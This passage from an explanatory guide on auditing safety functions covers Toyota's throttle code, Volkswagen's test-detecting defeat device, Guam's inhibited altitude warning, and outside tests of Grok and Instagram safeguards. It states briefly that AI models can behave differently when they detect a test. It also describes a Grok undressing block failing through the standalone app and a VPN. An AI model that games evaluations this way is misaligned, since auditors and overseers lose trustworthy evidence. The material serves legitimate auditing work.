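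The entries in the last column need testing, because a countermand may work only within limits. NHTSA showed that a six-cylinder Camry travelling at up to 30 mph could still slow at 0.25 g with the throttle open to 35 degrees and no power assistance for the brakes, but the driver had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force (about 500 newtons). "The driver can brake" would be a misleading entry if many drivers couldn't press that hard.

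The auditor then compares each row with what users have been told. A row that appears in no manual or training course may be hidden control logic. The row for MCAS would have had no matching entry in the 737 MAX pilots' manual, and its "how often" column would have shown no limit. Manuals also sometimes describe an override that does not always work, such as braking when the pedal had short-circuited.

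Even a complete manual may not be enough to teach users how the controls work. NASA concluded from complaints that some drivers did not know that they could shift to neutral without harming the engine, or that pumping the brakes could reduce braking power. Turning off the engine could also require different steps when the car was moving than when it was parked.

An authority table works for AI agents too. Suppose a shop's chatbot can refund up to £50 at a time after reading a customer's message and the order records. If nothing limits the number of refunds, the £50 cap gives little protection. If the shop has told its accountants that a person approves every refund, an auditor can also see from the table that this is false.

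### How much a second sensor helps

When the table shows that a dangerous action depends on one sensor, the obvious remedy is to add a second and compare their readings. Suppose a sensor becomes dangerously wrong once in 100,000 hours. If two such sensors fail independently, the chance that both go wrong in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

That figure is far too optimistic if anything can affect both sensors. Ice may block them together, or the same workshop may calibrate both incorrectly. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, that cause makes both fail 5 times in 10 million hours. This common-cause failure is 5,000 times as likely as two independent failures in the same hour. The second sensor therefore reduces the danger by a factor of 20, rather than the factor of 100,000 obtained by simple multiplication.

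The FAA limits how often a failure may occur according to how severe it would be. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million flight hours for a hazardous failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

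| Event in the example | Chance per hour | Worst effect the FAA's figures would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor is dangerously wrong | 1 in 100,000 | Major |
| Both of two sensors are wrong, independently | 1 in 10 billion | Catastrophic |
| A shared cause makes both wrong | 5 in 10 million | Major |
| The sensors disagree and the function shuts off | About 2 in 100,000 | Major, but only just |

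The FAA accepts up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic failures, but the common-cause figure is too high for the hazardous limit even with that allowance, and it is 500 times the catastrophic limit. To meet the catastrophic limit without the allowance, shared causes would have to account for no more than 0.01% of failures, which would be very hard to demonstrate for two identical sensors. Meeting the numerical limit would not be enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Different kinds of sensors, with separate wiring and power, are usually a better defence than more sensors of the same kind.

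The last row shows the drawback of comparing the sensors. Either sensor can now cause a disagreement, so the function shuts off about twice as often as the single sensor would have been wrong. The comparison replaces false actions with a disabled function, which is usually an improvement if somebody knows the function is off. If nobody knows, and mechanics test the function every 1,000 hours, it will be off about 1% of the time. With a warning and a repair within ten hours, it will be off about 0.02% of the time. An older version of the US aviation rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required warnings that alert the crew to unsafe system conditions and let them take corrective action.

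A third sensor would let the function continue after one failure, because the software could follow the two that still agreed. It would not protect against a cause of failure that affects all three sensors.

### Two examinations of Toyota's throttle software

A fault tree's quality is limited by how well the auditor knows the software, and two teams that read Toyota's code came to different conclusions. The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* and Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a set of slides for a trial, describe the teams' access.

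NASA's software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in Toyota-controlled offices, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take any code away. Toyota flew in specialists, met with the team several times a day and responded to more than 100 formal requests. The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code, partly with static analysis, in which a program looks for likely mistakes in code without running it. NASA used three specialised tools as well as a compiler's own warnings because, in its experience, such tools overlap remarkably little in what they flag, which makes a clean result from any one of them weak evidence.

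The team also used model checking, which explores every sequence of events that a model of the software allows. It modeled the parts most likely to open the throttle by mistake, such as those that process the pedal signals. The checks found several potential problems, but all required unrealistic delays and none led to unintended acceleration. Such a check can prove a model correct, but the real software may differ from it.

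NASA did not find that the electronics were a likely cause of the large throttle openings in drivers' complaints. It could imagine a main processor malfunction that opened the throttle while everything else appeared normal, but it found no way for the code to produce one. The report warned that a lack of proof "does not vindicate the system".

Lawyers suing Toyota hired the software engineer Michael Barr later in 2011, according to his 2013 slides, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*. His team had access to the code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. The slides list several points on which NASA had been misinformed or lacked information.

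| Subject | NASA's information | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of critical variables | Always kept | Missing for the target throttle angle, among others |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Use of the stack, a limited area of working memory | 41% | 94% in the worst case |
| Code of the separate monitor chip | Not provided | Reviewed, and found not to detect every malfunction |

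The main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks. One of them, known in court as Task X, calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. A memory error could stop this task while another task kept holding the throttle open. This is a common-cause failure inside a program, since one error would disable both the driver's control and most of the protection against losing it. In a vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car went past 90 mph after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

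The monitor chip could still cut the engine when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the chip acted only after the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota over a fatal crash, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr had testified that a failure of Task X was more likely than not the cause. In his 2014 slides on the case, Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, listed 150 feet (46 metres) of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open during braking.

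The engineer David Cummings disputed the explanation of the crash. The monitor chip would have acted unless the driver was already braking when Task X stopped. But a driver who has moved from the accelerator to the brake has normally let the throttle close, so the last angle the task stored would have been idle. Something else would have had to open the throttle. Barr's slides allow for this, since one memory error might both stop the task and change the stored angle, but nobody has shown that this happened in that car, and restarting the engine would have erased the evidence.

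Both men had worked for interested parties. Barr worked for the plaintiffs, and Cummings worked for carmakers after reviewing the trial. Engineers were still arguing about the case in December 2017, in a mailing-list thread called *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*. One participant pointed out that Toyota could have challenged the evidence in detail at the trial but had not.

The evidence for the design weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that they caused the crash, but an auditor needs only the former to ask for a redesign. The episode also shows that relying on a maker's answers is risky, even when the auditor has the source code. NASA's team asked most of its questions several times, but repeated answers from one company are not independent evidence. Auditors can measure some things themselves, such as stack use, by filling the unused memory with a known pattern,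 running the system hard, and checking how much of the pattern the software has overwritten.

### Volkswagen's software that recognised a test

Unlike Toyota's engineers, Volkswagen's were trying to deceive a test, although the case concerned emissions and not a safety function. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, yet both met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating.

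The road measurements revealed the difference in behaviour but not the rule behind it. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found that rule in the software of the engine computer, which Bosch had made. Its documentation called the rule the "acoustic condition". It worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked temperatures and air pressure. The permitted ranges were so wide that almost any trip qualified, and the car began in its clean mode.
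2. The software tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment and compared this with the profiles of official emissions tests. These tests are public. The main US city test, for example, takes 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km.
3. If the car strayed outside a profile, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Some later profiles also ruled out a test if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from the centre for a second, since a car on laboratory rollers does not need to turn.
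4. Once it had ruled out every profile, the software switched to settings that allowed higher emissions.

The software treated each drive as a test until it detected evidence to the contrary. If it wrongly classified an ordinary trip as a test, the car ran cleaner and the error did not expose the cheating. An auditor who took the car for a short drive on the road might therefore have seen only the clean mode.

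General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the Cadillacs' software changed the fuel mixture when it was on. Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X used a simple timer to reduce its emissions controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started.

To search for Volkswagen's rule on a larger scale, the researchers wrote CurveDiff, a program that looks for the comparison with test profiles and extracts its settings. They analysed 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device, the regulators' term for such logic, in 406 of them. Most of the software came from the Volkswagen group, so the result cannot be generalised to the whole industry.

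The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen and Fiat had enabled it by choosing the settings. To detect the deception, an auditor would have had to read the code and settings together and compare them with the official tests, because the code alone showed an adjustable function with a harmless name and the settings alone were tables of numbers.

An auditor can look for similar logic in a safety function by searching the code and settings for values from published tests. For automatic braking, these would include the speeds and distances in NHTSA's track procedures. The auditor then lists every place where a comparison with one of these values changes what the system does. Volkswagen's acoustic condition would have stood out in an authority table because that one switch affected many parts of the engine.

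### Secrecy, updates and learned decisions

Makers treat code as a trade secret, which limits who can perform an audit and who can check one. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the agency and NASA reached their conclusions. Contag and colleagues relied on documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had obtained and traded. They checked that key parts matched the software but could not be completely certain that the documents were authentic.

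Without such documents, the auditor has to reconstruct the logic from the machine code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for running device software in an emulator, notes that real device software often lacks both the names of its parts and a map of its memory. The software is also closely tied to its hardware, so the auditor may have to imitate the hardware to run it. *Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious emissions controls by testing the vehicle, without needing the code.

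Updates also make findings outdated. Volkswagen's software had no test profiles in an early version, seven in a later one and ten from 2009. A review applies only to the version the auditor examined, which is one reason to record that version's hash. When a new version is released, the auditor needs to compare both its code and its settings with the previous version's. The auditor can then concentrate on what has changed, but a small change can affect old code elsewhere, as it did with the AOA Disagree alert.

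Neural networks are harder still, because they learn their decisions from examples and no line of code states them. If a network turns camera images into braking commands, an auditor can still trace which cameras supply it and which ordinary code limits its output. The authority table can therefore still record how hard the network can brake and who can override it. What the auditor can't read off is the condition under which it will brake. Contag and colleagues could search for Volkswagen's test profiles because somebody had entered them as curves, whereas a network might learn to distinguish a test track from a public road without containing anything so recognisable. (Methods for searching a model's weights come later.)

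## Triggering a safety function to see whether it acts

If an auditor can't tell from a neural network's weights when a car will brake, they can put a dummy in its path and watch. Trigger tests like this are just as useful for ordinary software, because a setting that looks reasonable on paper can prevent a warning from going off. On Guam, FAA staff repeatedly checked a warning system with this problem for two and a half years before an airliner crashed.

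### Guam: six checks of a warning that could not act

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) runs on air traffic controllers' radar computers and compares each aircraft's altitude with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, a label flashes on the controller's screen and an alarm sounds. The controller then warns the pilot by radio. The FAA installed MSAW on Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles (102 km) of the radar.

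Because the warning caused many nuisance alarms, the FAA prepared new settings in March 1993 that limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. According to the FAA's timeline in the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff on Guam, at the regional office and at the agency's technical centre reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure, but no record of the agreement exists. The settings took effect in February 1995. The ring covered 3.6% of the original area, and nearly all of it was open sea.

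The FAA told investigators in writing that turning MSAW off required a waiver from headquarters, which Guam never had (*FAA's Response to Questions Regarding MSAW at Guam CERAP & Tower*, 1997). But changing the local settings could have almost the same effect without a waiver.

The table lists the checks that followed. It draws on those answers and on the NTSB's investigation report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

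| When | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | A technician made the computer sound the alarm | Logged as done |
| Monthly | A technician simulated an aircraft flying too low | Logged as done |
| July 1995 | FAA evaluation of the radar centre | Noted that MSAW was inhibited |
| 1995 | National review of MSAW settings at 190 sites | Raised no objection to Guam |
| September 1996 | Technical inspection of the radar computer | Did not examine MSAW separately |
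| April 1997 | Second FAA evaluation of the radar centre | Did not mention that MSAW was inhibited |

The July 1995 evaluation found the problem, but the FAA had no established policy on MSAW, so the evaluators listed the inhibition as "informational" and nobody had to correct it. Their report also mentioned a notice to pilots, which investigators could not find. In April 1996 Guam received new software with the same ring.

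The national review followed the crash of a business jet near Washington in 1994. The NTSB had asked the FAA to check all the local settings, including those for general terrain warnings. In January 1996 the FAA replied that it had finished and had verified the alignment of the "capture boxes", the areas around each runway approach where special rules apply. The NTSB accepted the reply, although a site could have correctly aligned boxes and still have no warning inside 54 miles.

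The monthly test should have exposed the ring, and the FAA did not explain in its answers why the test didn't. A technician who happened to place the simulated aircraft between 54 and 55 miles out would have seen a normal warning. It is also possible that someone signed the log without doing the test properly.

At the NTSB's *Public Hearing in Connection with the Investigation of Aircraft Accident* (1998), FAA manager Sabra Kaulia testified that Guam's MSAW had been operating in accordance with established standards and policies, but agreed that in practice it had been no different from a system that was completely shut off. An auditor who checked only for compliance would therefore have found no problem to report.

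### The crash and the missing minute

On the night of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 carrying 254 people, was approaching Guam in rain. It descended too early and hit a hill about three nautical miles from the airport, killing 228 people.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed the inhibited warning and the FAA's poor management of MSAW as contributing factors. In a simulation with the original settings, the alarm sounded 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to call the airport tower and for the tower controller to call the crew.

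That conclusion is plausible but perhaps a little optimistic. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight, so he would have depended on the alarm to get his attention, and controllers at other sites had learned to ignore it. One told the FAA, "Visitors hear the alarm more than we do."

Guam had a second radar system, for traffic further from the airport, with its own low-altitude warning. This warning did activate about six seconds before the crash, but only on the screen. The length of its alarm sound was adjustable and had been set to zero seconds, which the FAA understood to be accepted practice for that kind of radar.

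The FAA adjusted the settings to reduce nuisance alarms and restored MSAW on 23 August, 17 days after the crash. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained, but the change shows that the FAA could have kept the warning on. The temporary measure had lasted 30 months, and an expiry date in a bypass register might have prompted someone to look for a better solution sooner.

### What the FAA found elsewhere

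After the crash, the FAA recertified MSAW at all 193 sites that had it and found a fault at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. The agency also sent aircraft to test the warning at 23 sites. At Florence, South Carolina, it found an area where the warning was inhibited without the FAA's knowledge. Until then, the FAA had not required ground or flight checks of MSAW when a new radar entered service. Flight International reported that, according to the agency, neither fault had caused any known incident.

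The settings review and the flight test found different faults because they have different limits. A settings review can cover every site and every square mile, but the reviewer has to understand what the values do. In a flight test, the inspector needs to know only that the alarm should sound. The test checks the whole chain from the radar to the loudspeaker, but only where the aircraft flies.

Few people at the FAA's sites understood the values. The agency interviewed staff at ten sites, and Dunham summarised the results in *NTSB Staff Review and Conclusions*. Controllers generally did not know where the inhibited areas were or who could approve them. Technicians were comfortable certifying the horns, lights and displays, but considered the software the controllers' responsibility. This division of work may explain why Guam's weekly test covered the alarm but not the steps that trigger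 it.

The ten-site review also found that one tower and two radar centres had entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level. At two of the three, every altitude was hundreds of feet too low. If the ground is 700 feet above sea level and the alarm should sound when an aircraft is less than 500 feet above it, the correct setting is 1,200 feet. Entering 500 would put the threshold 200 feet underground, so no aircraft could trigger the alarm before crashing.

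A team of computer experts later found that nearly half of the 130 smaller airports with MSAW needed repairs, according to the Associated Press' *Low-level radar system faulted in fatal crashes* (1999), which summarised a USA Today investigation. This suggests that the first recertification, which had found a problem only at Fayetteville, was not very thorough. It doesn't mean that half the airports had no warning, because some of the repairs were probably minor, such as correcting the height of an obstacle. The FAA said it would have had difficulty fixing the faults before it acquired new database tools in 1997.

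### How many sites to test

Flight tests are expensive, so an operator with many sites will usually test a sample. Suppose two of the 193 sites are faulty and the operator picks 23 at random. The chance that the sample misses both faulty sites is 170/193 × 169/192, or 77.5%, so it has only a 22% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to test 150 sites.

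Small samples are much better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If half of 130 airports have a fault, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 97% of the time.

If the FAA chose the 23 sites at random, one bad site among them suggests about eight in all 193, though the true number could be anywhere from one to about 40. After Florence, the FAA therefore had reason to expect further faults. If all 23 sites had passed, that would have been only moderately reassuring, because even with 22 faulty sites among the 193, a random sample of 23 has about a 5% chance of missing them all.

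These estimates require choosing sites at random, but an auditor who mainly wants to find faults can do better by starting with the sites most likely to have them. The cause at Fayetteville was a new radar, and on Guam it was an unusual number of nuisance alarms. An auditor of a chatbot could similarly start with regions or models the operator has recently added, and with customers who have complained about blocked requests.

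### How often to test

If a function passes a trigger test and then fails silently, nobody will know until the next test. Failures can happen at any point between tests, so a failed function goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The fraction of time the function is unavailable is therefore roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the interval.

A safety function that fails silently once every ten years on average and is tested yearly will be unavailable about 5% of the time (0.1 failures per year × an average of 0.5 years until the next test). Monthly testing reduces this to about 0.4%.

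Some functions have to be out of service during a test, so testing more often isn't always better. The table is based on the assumption that each test takes the same function out of service for one hour.

| Test interval | Hours a year failed and unnoticed | Hours a year off for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 438 | 1 | 439 |
| Month | 37 | 12 | 49 |
| Week | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Day | 1 | 365 | 366 |

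The best interval in this example is about two and a half weeks. If a test can run without interrupting the function, as it usually can with a chatbot's filter, the values in the third column become zero and the operator might as well test every hour.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test detects every kind of failure. By 1999 the FAA was inspecting MSAW monthly and checking each site with an aircraft every 18 months. Suppose, for illustration, that the monthly inspection catches four faults in five and only the aircraft check can catch the rest. A warning that fails once in ten years would be unavailable about 1.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, mostly because of the one fault in five that the inspection misses. The operator would therefore gain more by increasing the frequency of aircraft checks than by inspecting every week.

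Aviation regulators now make such tests part of approving new aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, covers catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. Manufacturers must limit the likelihood of such combinations. If their safety assessments identify maintenance tasks as necessary, such as inspections for latent failures, they must include those tasks in the airworthiness limitations section of the maintenance instructions. Under the old rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure would cause an accident, and inspections for significant latent failures were industry practice but not compulsory.

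Regular inspection can greatly reduce the risk from a hidden failure. In an invented example, a pump fails once in a million flight hours, which is catastrophic only if a protective valve has already failed. The valve fails equally often, without any sign until it is checked. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it is broken 0.05% of the time on average, and the two failures coincide about once in two billion hours, which is within the FAA's limit of once in a billion. If nobody checks it during the aircraft's 60,000-hour life, the combination is nearly 60 times as likely, which is almost 30 times the limit.

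In May 2010, an advisory group recommended common criteria for latent failures, but Europe did not adopt them until January 2020. The criteria apply to manufacturers seeking approval for a design, so they do little for aircraft already in service.

### Designing a harmless trigger

A trigger must be harmless even if the safety function does nothing, because the test is meant to reveal that failure. An FAA crew testing the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) system can fly low in clear weather, when they can see the ground and don't need the warning. Track tests of automatic braking use a dummy pedestrian or a soft imitation car that comes apart when hit. The imitation car's surfaces must resemble a real vehicle's to radar as well as to cameras, or a car with working automatic braking may fail the test.

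Antivirus software has an especially convenient trigger, the EICAR test file, named after the European antivirus research institute that helped develop it. The file contains 68 ordinary characters, and antivirus makers have agreed to treat it as a virus. If the scanner is off, opening the file on an old enough system only displays a line of text. An auditor can attach the file to an email, put it in a compressed folder or save it on a shared drive to find out which of these routes the scanner covers.

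AI guardrails seem to have no shared equivalent, though individual companies offer something similar. Anthropic, for example, has published a string of characters that makes its service return a refusal, so developers can check how their software handles refusals. If a guardrail has a list of blocked words, an operator can also make a trigger by adding a nonsense word to the list. The operator can then send that word through the web app, the direct connection and the agent. If the word gets through on one route, the guardrail is probably not attached there.

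Artificial triggers, such as the EICAR antivirus test file or a nonsense word that a guardrail is set to block, show that a filter is connected, but not that it can detect harmful content. A scanner can detect the EICAR file and miss a new virus, and a guardrail can block the nonsense word while its violence classifier is off. To test the classifier, the auditor needs realistic violent text that is safe to handle, such as battle scenes from published novels.

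The auditor should choose examples just above and just below the threshold. A filter that blocks at medium severity should block a passage rated medium and allow one rated low. Testing one passage on each side of the threshold for each of Microsoft's four categories of harm, in both prompts and answers, takes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 tests. An extreme example alone would not reveal that somebody had raised the threshold from medium to high, because the filter would block it at either setting. Likewise, flying far below the safe altitude could set off a minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) even if its threshold were 200 feet too low, so the test would miss the error.

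### How a passed test can mislead

Many tests skip the early steps that a safety function depends on. The weekly test of Guam's low-altitude warning system set a few bits in the computer's memory, which sounded the alarm without involving the radar, the terrain map or the ring within which warnings were suppressed. The check of the angle-of-attack vane on grounded 737 MAX aircraft was much better because it started at the sensor. An AI operator repeats Guam's mistake if it sends test prompts straight to the classifier, because this does not show whether users' prompts reach it.

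Other tests stop before checking whether an alert reaches the person who must act on it. In October 1996, a small aircraft crashed in Maryland, killing all three people on board. The minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system had issued four alerts, but none of the controllers remembered seeing or hearing them. An NTSB investigator who visited the radar room found heavy paper taped over its only MSAW loudspeaker. A technician who checked only the computer's output would have found nothing wrong.

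Guam's airport tower had a less visible problem of the same kind. In September 1999 FAA managers told the NTSB that the tower was now receiving the alarm sound. Two weeks later it emerged that the tower had the equipment but got no alarms. The software sent them only to the facility responsible for the aircraft's label on the radar screen, and the radar centre never handed that responsibility to the tower. The FAA reconfigured the system on 24 October to sound the alarm in both places. Triggering the alarm once, with somebody listening in the tower, would have revealed the fault before FAA managers told the NTSB that the alarm worked.

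A test can also disable the function it is meant to check. When the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began in 1979, closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and had probably forgotten to reopen them. An operator noticed the closed valves eight minutes into the accident, though investigators did not think this delay determined the outcome.

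Testing more often does not reduce the risk that a safety function is off because testers forgot to restore it. If they forget once in every 500 tests, and nobody notices until the next test, the function is off for 0.2% of the time, whatever the interval between tests. The best protection is to trigger the function again briefly after it is back in service. In software, the test script can restore the original setting even if the test stops halfway, then send one more trigger to confirm that the filter blocks it.

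A system may behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed its engine software to do this, and AI models can do it too. A system can also perform better in tests than in use without any intent to deceive, for example if engineers tune automatic braking on the same dummies and at the same speeds that the official procedure uses. An auditor can guard against both problems by changing details that should make no difference. If a car stops for the standard dummy at 40 km/h but hits one in a long coat at 43 km/h, the official result is weak evidence that it will stop for pedestrians.

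## Testing from outside, without the operator's help

An auditor can run trigger tests without the operator's help by using the service as an ordinary customer. The auditor has no settings page or approved baseline to consult, and so compares the service with the company's public statements about it.

### From a published claim to a pass mark

The auditor first turns the claim into something that can visibly succeed or fail:

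1. Copy the claim word for word, with its date, and note which products, users and countries it covers.
2. Write prompts or actions that the safety function must stop if the claim is true, and a few harmless ones that it should let through.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many.
4. Open ordinary accounts, varying the region, the user's stated age and the interface.
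5. Run the whole set, then run it again weeks later.
6. Keep unedited screen recordings, with the date, account and app version.

The test includes harmless requests because a service that is down, or that has blocked the test account, would otherwise look safe. The exact wording of any safety promise also matters, because when a provider leaves its filters off by default, a harmful answer breaks a promise only if someone promised to block it.

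X, Elon Musk's social network, made a promise of this kind in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users worldwide. Diciu, in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*, quotes a second, narrower statement that X blocks users from generating such images through Grok on X where they are illegal. Neither statement covers Grok's standalone app, where Guardian reporters could still make such images. That was a serious gap, but it didn't show that X had broken its promise.

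CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a 26 January test of Grok's block on edits that undress people in photographs. A reporter consented to the use of their own photograph, which made the test request harmless. CBS News tried both the standalone Grok app and the tool for verified users on X, from a device in the UK and through a VPN (a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country) set to Belgium and the United States. The edits still worked. CBS News didn't report how many attempts it made, so the test shows that the block could fail but not how often.

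NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told it in invented scenarios that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Reuters could not tell whether the fall was a real change or chance. A gap that large would appear at least one time in ten if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the reporters would have needed about 130 prompts in each round.

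They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined all of them. This control showed that a working safeguard could detect the requests.

Later reports on Grok are harder to interpret as tests of the block. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform in June. Old images can stay online after a block starts working, so only new requests would test it. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November. If the allegation about spicy mode is right, some of the images came from a feature working as designed. An outside tester who sees only the images can't tell whether they came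 from that feature or from a failed block.

### How many probes, and how many accounts

An auditor can rarely tell from a single response whether a guardrail is on, because every guardrail misses some harmful requests and the model may refuse others without one. Suppose a service stops 95% of an auditor's probes when its guardrail is on, and the model alone refuses 60% when it is off. The auditor would then expect about one probe in 20 to get through with the guardrail on and eight in 20 with it off, and needs a rule for telling the two cases apart.

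| Rule for calling the guardrail off | Chance of error if it is on | Chance of error if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more of 10 probes get through | 1.2% | 17% |
| 4 or more of 23 get through | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 or more of 23 get through | 0.5% | 2% |

With 23 probes, the auditor can choose which error to make rarer. A threshold of five is better for deciding whether to accuse a company publicly, and four is better for deciding where to look more closely.

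The calculation depends on two rates that an outsider doesn't know. If the same model is available to rent, the auditor can estimate them by running the probes with a filter on and off. The test gets weaker as models get better at refusing. If the model alone refuses 90% of the probes, the rule of five in 23 misses a switched-off guardrail 93% of the time, and getting back to the original error rates would take more than 500 probes. The probes also have to be reasonably independent. Twenty-three rewordings of one question may all succeed or fail together, and would then provide little more information than a single probe.

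Finding a gap that affects only some accounts takes many more tests. If 1% of accounts lack protection, an auditor needs to test 299 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one unprotected account, because the chance that all 299 are protected is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At 23 probes per account, that is 6,877 probes.

At an error rate of 0.5%, one or two protected accounts among the 299 will look unprotected by chance, compared with about three that really are unprotected. The auditor should therefore retest every suspicious account with 23 new probes. Only about one in 40,000 protected accounts would fail both tests.

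However, new accounts are not a random sample of a company's users. If the gap affects only accounts opened before a certain update, the auditor could open 299 new ones and never find it. Volunteers with older accounts can help detect such gaps.

### Forty-seven promises about teenagers

In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move teenagers on Instagram to Teen Accounts, which have protective settings. Meta's website listed 53 safety features and announcements. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, tested 47 of them, and the children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners published the results in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

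They opened accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for people trying to contact or harass teenagers. They left the teenagers' accounts on the default settings, as a parent might when setting up a new phone, and tested them immediately and again two weeks later. For each feature, they specified when it should act and what it should do. Béjar ran a first round in March 2025, and the researchers worked with him on a second in June and July.

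The testers rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a tester could get around it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described. They rated eight features green, nine yellow and 30 red, and nine of the red features never appeared.

These totals depend heavily on the pass mark, which was strict. A feature could not be green if users had to switch it on themselves or if it reduced harm without preventing it. Even counting yellow as a pass, only 17 of the 47 features (36%) offered some protection.

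The second round made the findings more useful. In March an adult's account could message a teenager who did not follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by July, but the testers saw no sign that it had removed the conversations they had already started. An auditor who tested only in July would have found the restriction working and missed those earlier conversations.

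Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. The testers used only iPhones and did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. Horwitz reported for Reuters that researchers at Northeastern University had corroborated the findings, but that corroboration is not fully independent because Cybersecurity for Democracy is partly based at the university.

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* describes a broader study of 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Thirty-five passed. Of the other 51, nine were missing, 34 were broken, and eight worked but were so deep in the settings that a child would probably never find them. Many of the filters relied on lists of blocked words, which a simple misspelling could defeat.

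TikTok replied that its own review had confirmed its features were working as intended. The researchers and the company could both be right, because a filter that blocks exactly the words on its list is working as intended even if it doesn't do what a parent would expect from the advertising. Auditors should therefore base the pass criteria on the company's public claims rather than the feature's design.

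### The developer interface and the website

Typing hundreds of questions into a chatbot by hand is slow, so researchers often send them automatically through the developer interface, or API. But the API may lack protections that ordinary users have. In an election test in early 2024, researchers and officials used APIs to question five models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) pointed out that querying models through APIs did not exactly represent how people use chatbots.

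Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, used APIs to look for a safety function that had faded without announcement. They gave models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, and repeated each one three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

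The 2022 model included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers to the questions, compared with 0.97% for the 2025 models. The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so they compared older and newer models, not the same service over time. The 2022 figure is uncertain because it comes from only one model, but the low 2025 figure is well supported. Two of the four models from that year gave no disclaimers, and the other two gave them about 2% of the time.

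The figures for images are less convincing. The paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 26% of skin images and 69% of chest X-rays. Averaging the four models equally gives about 10%, so the 1.05% seems to leave Gemini out.

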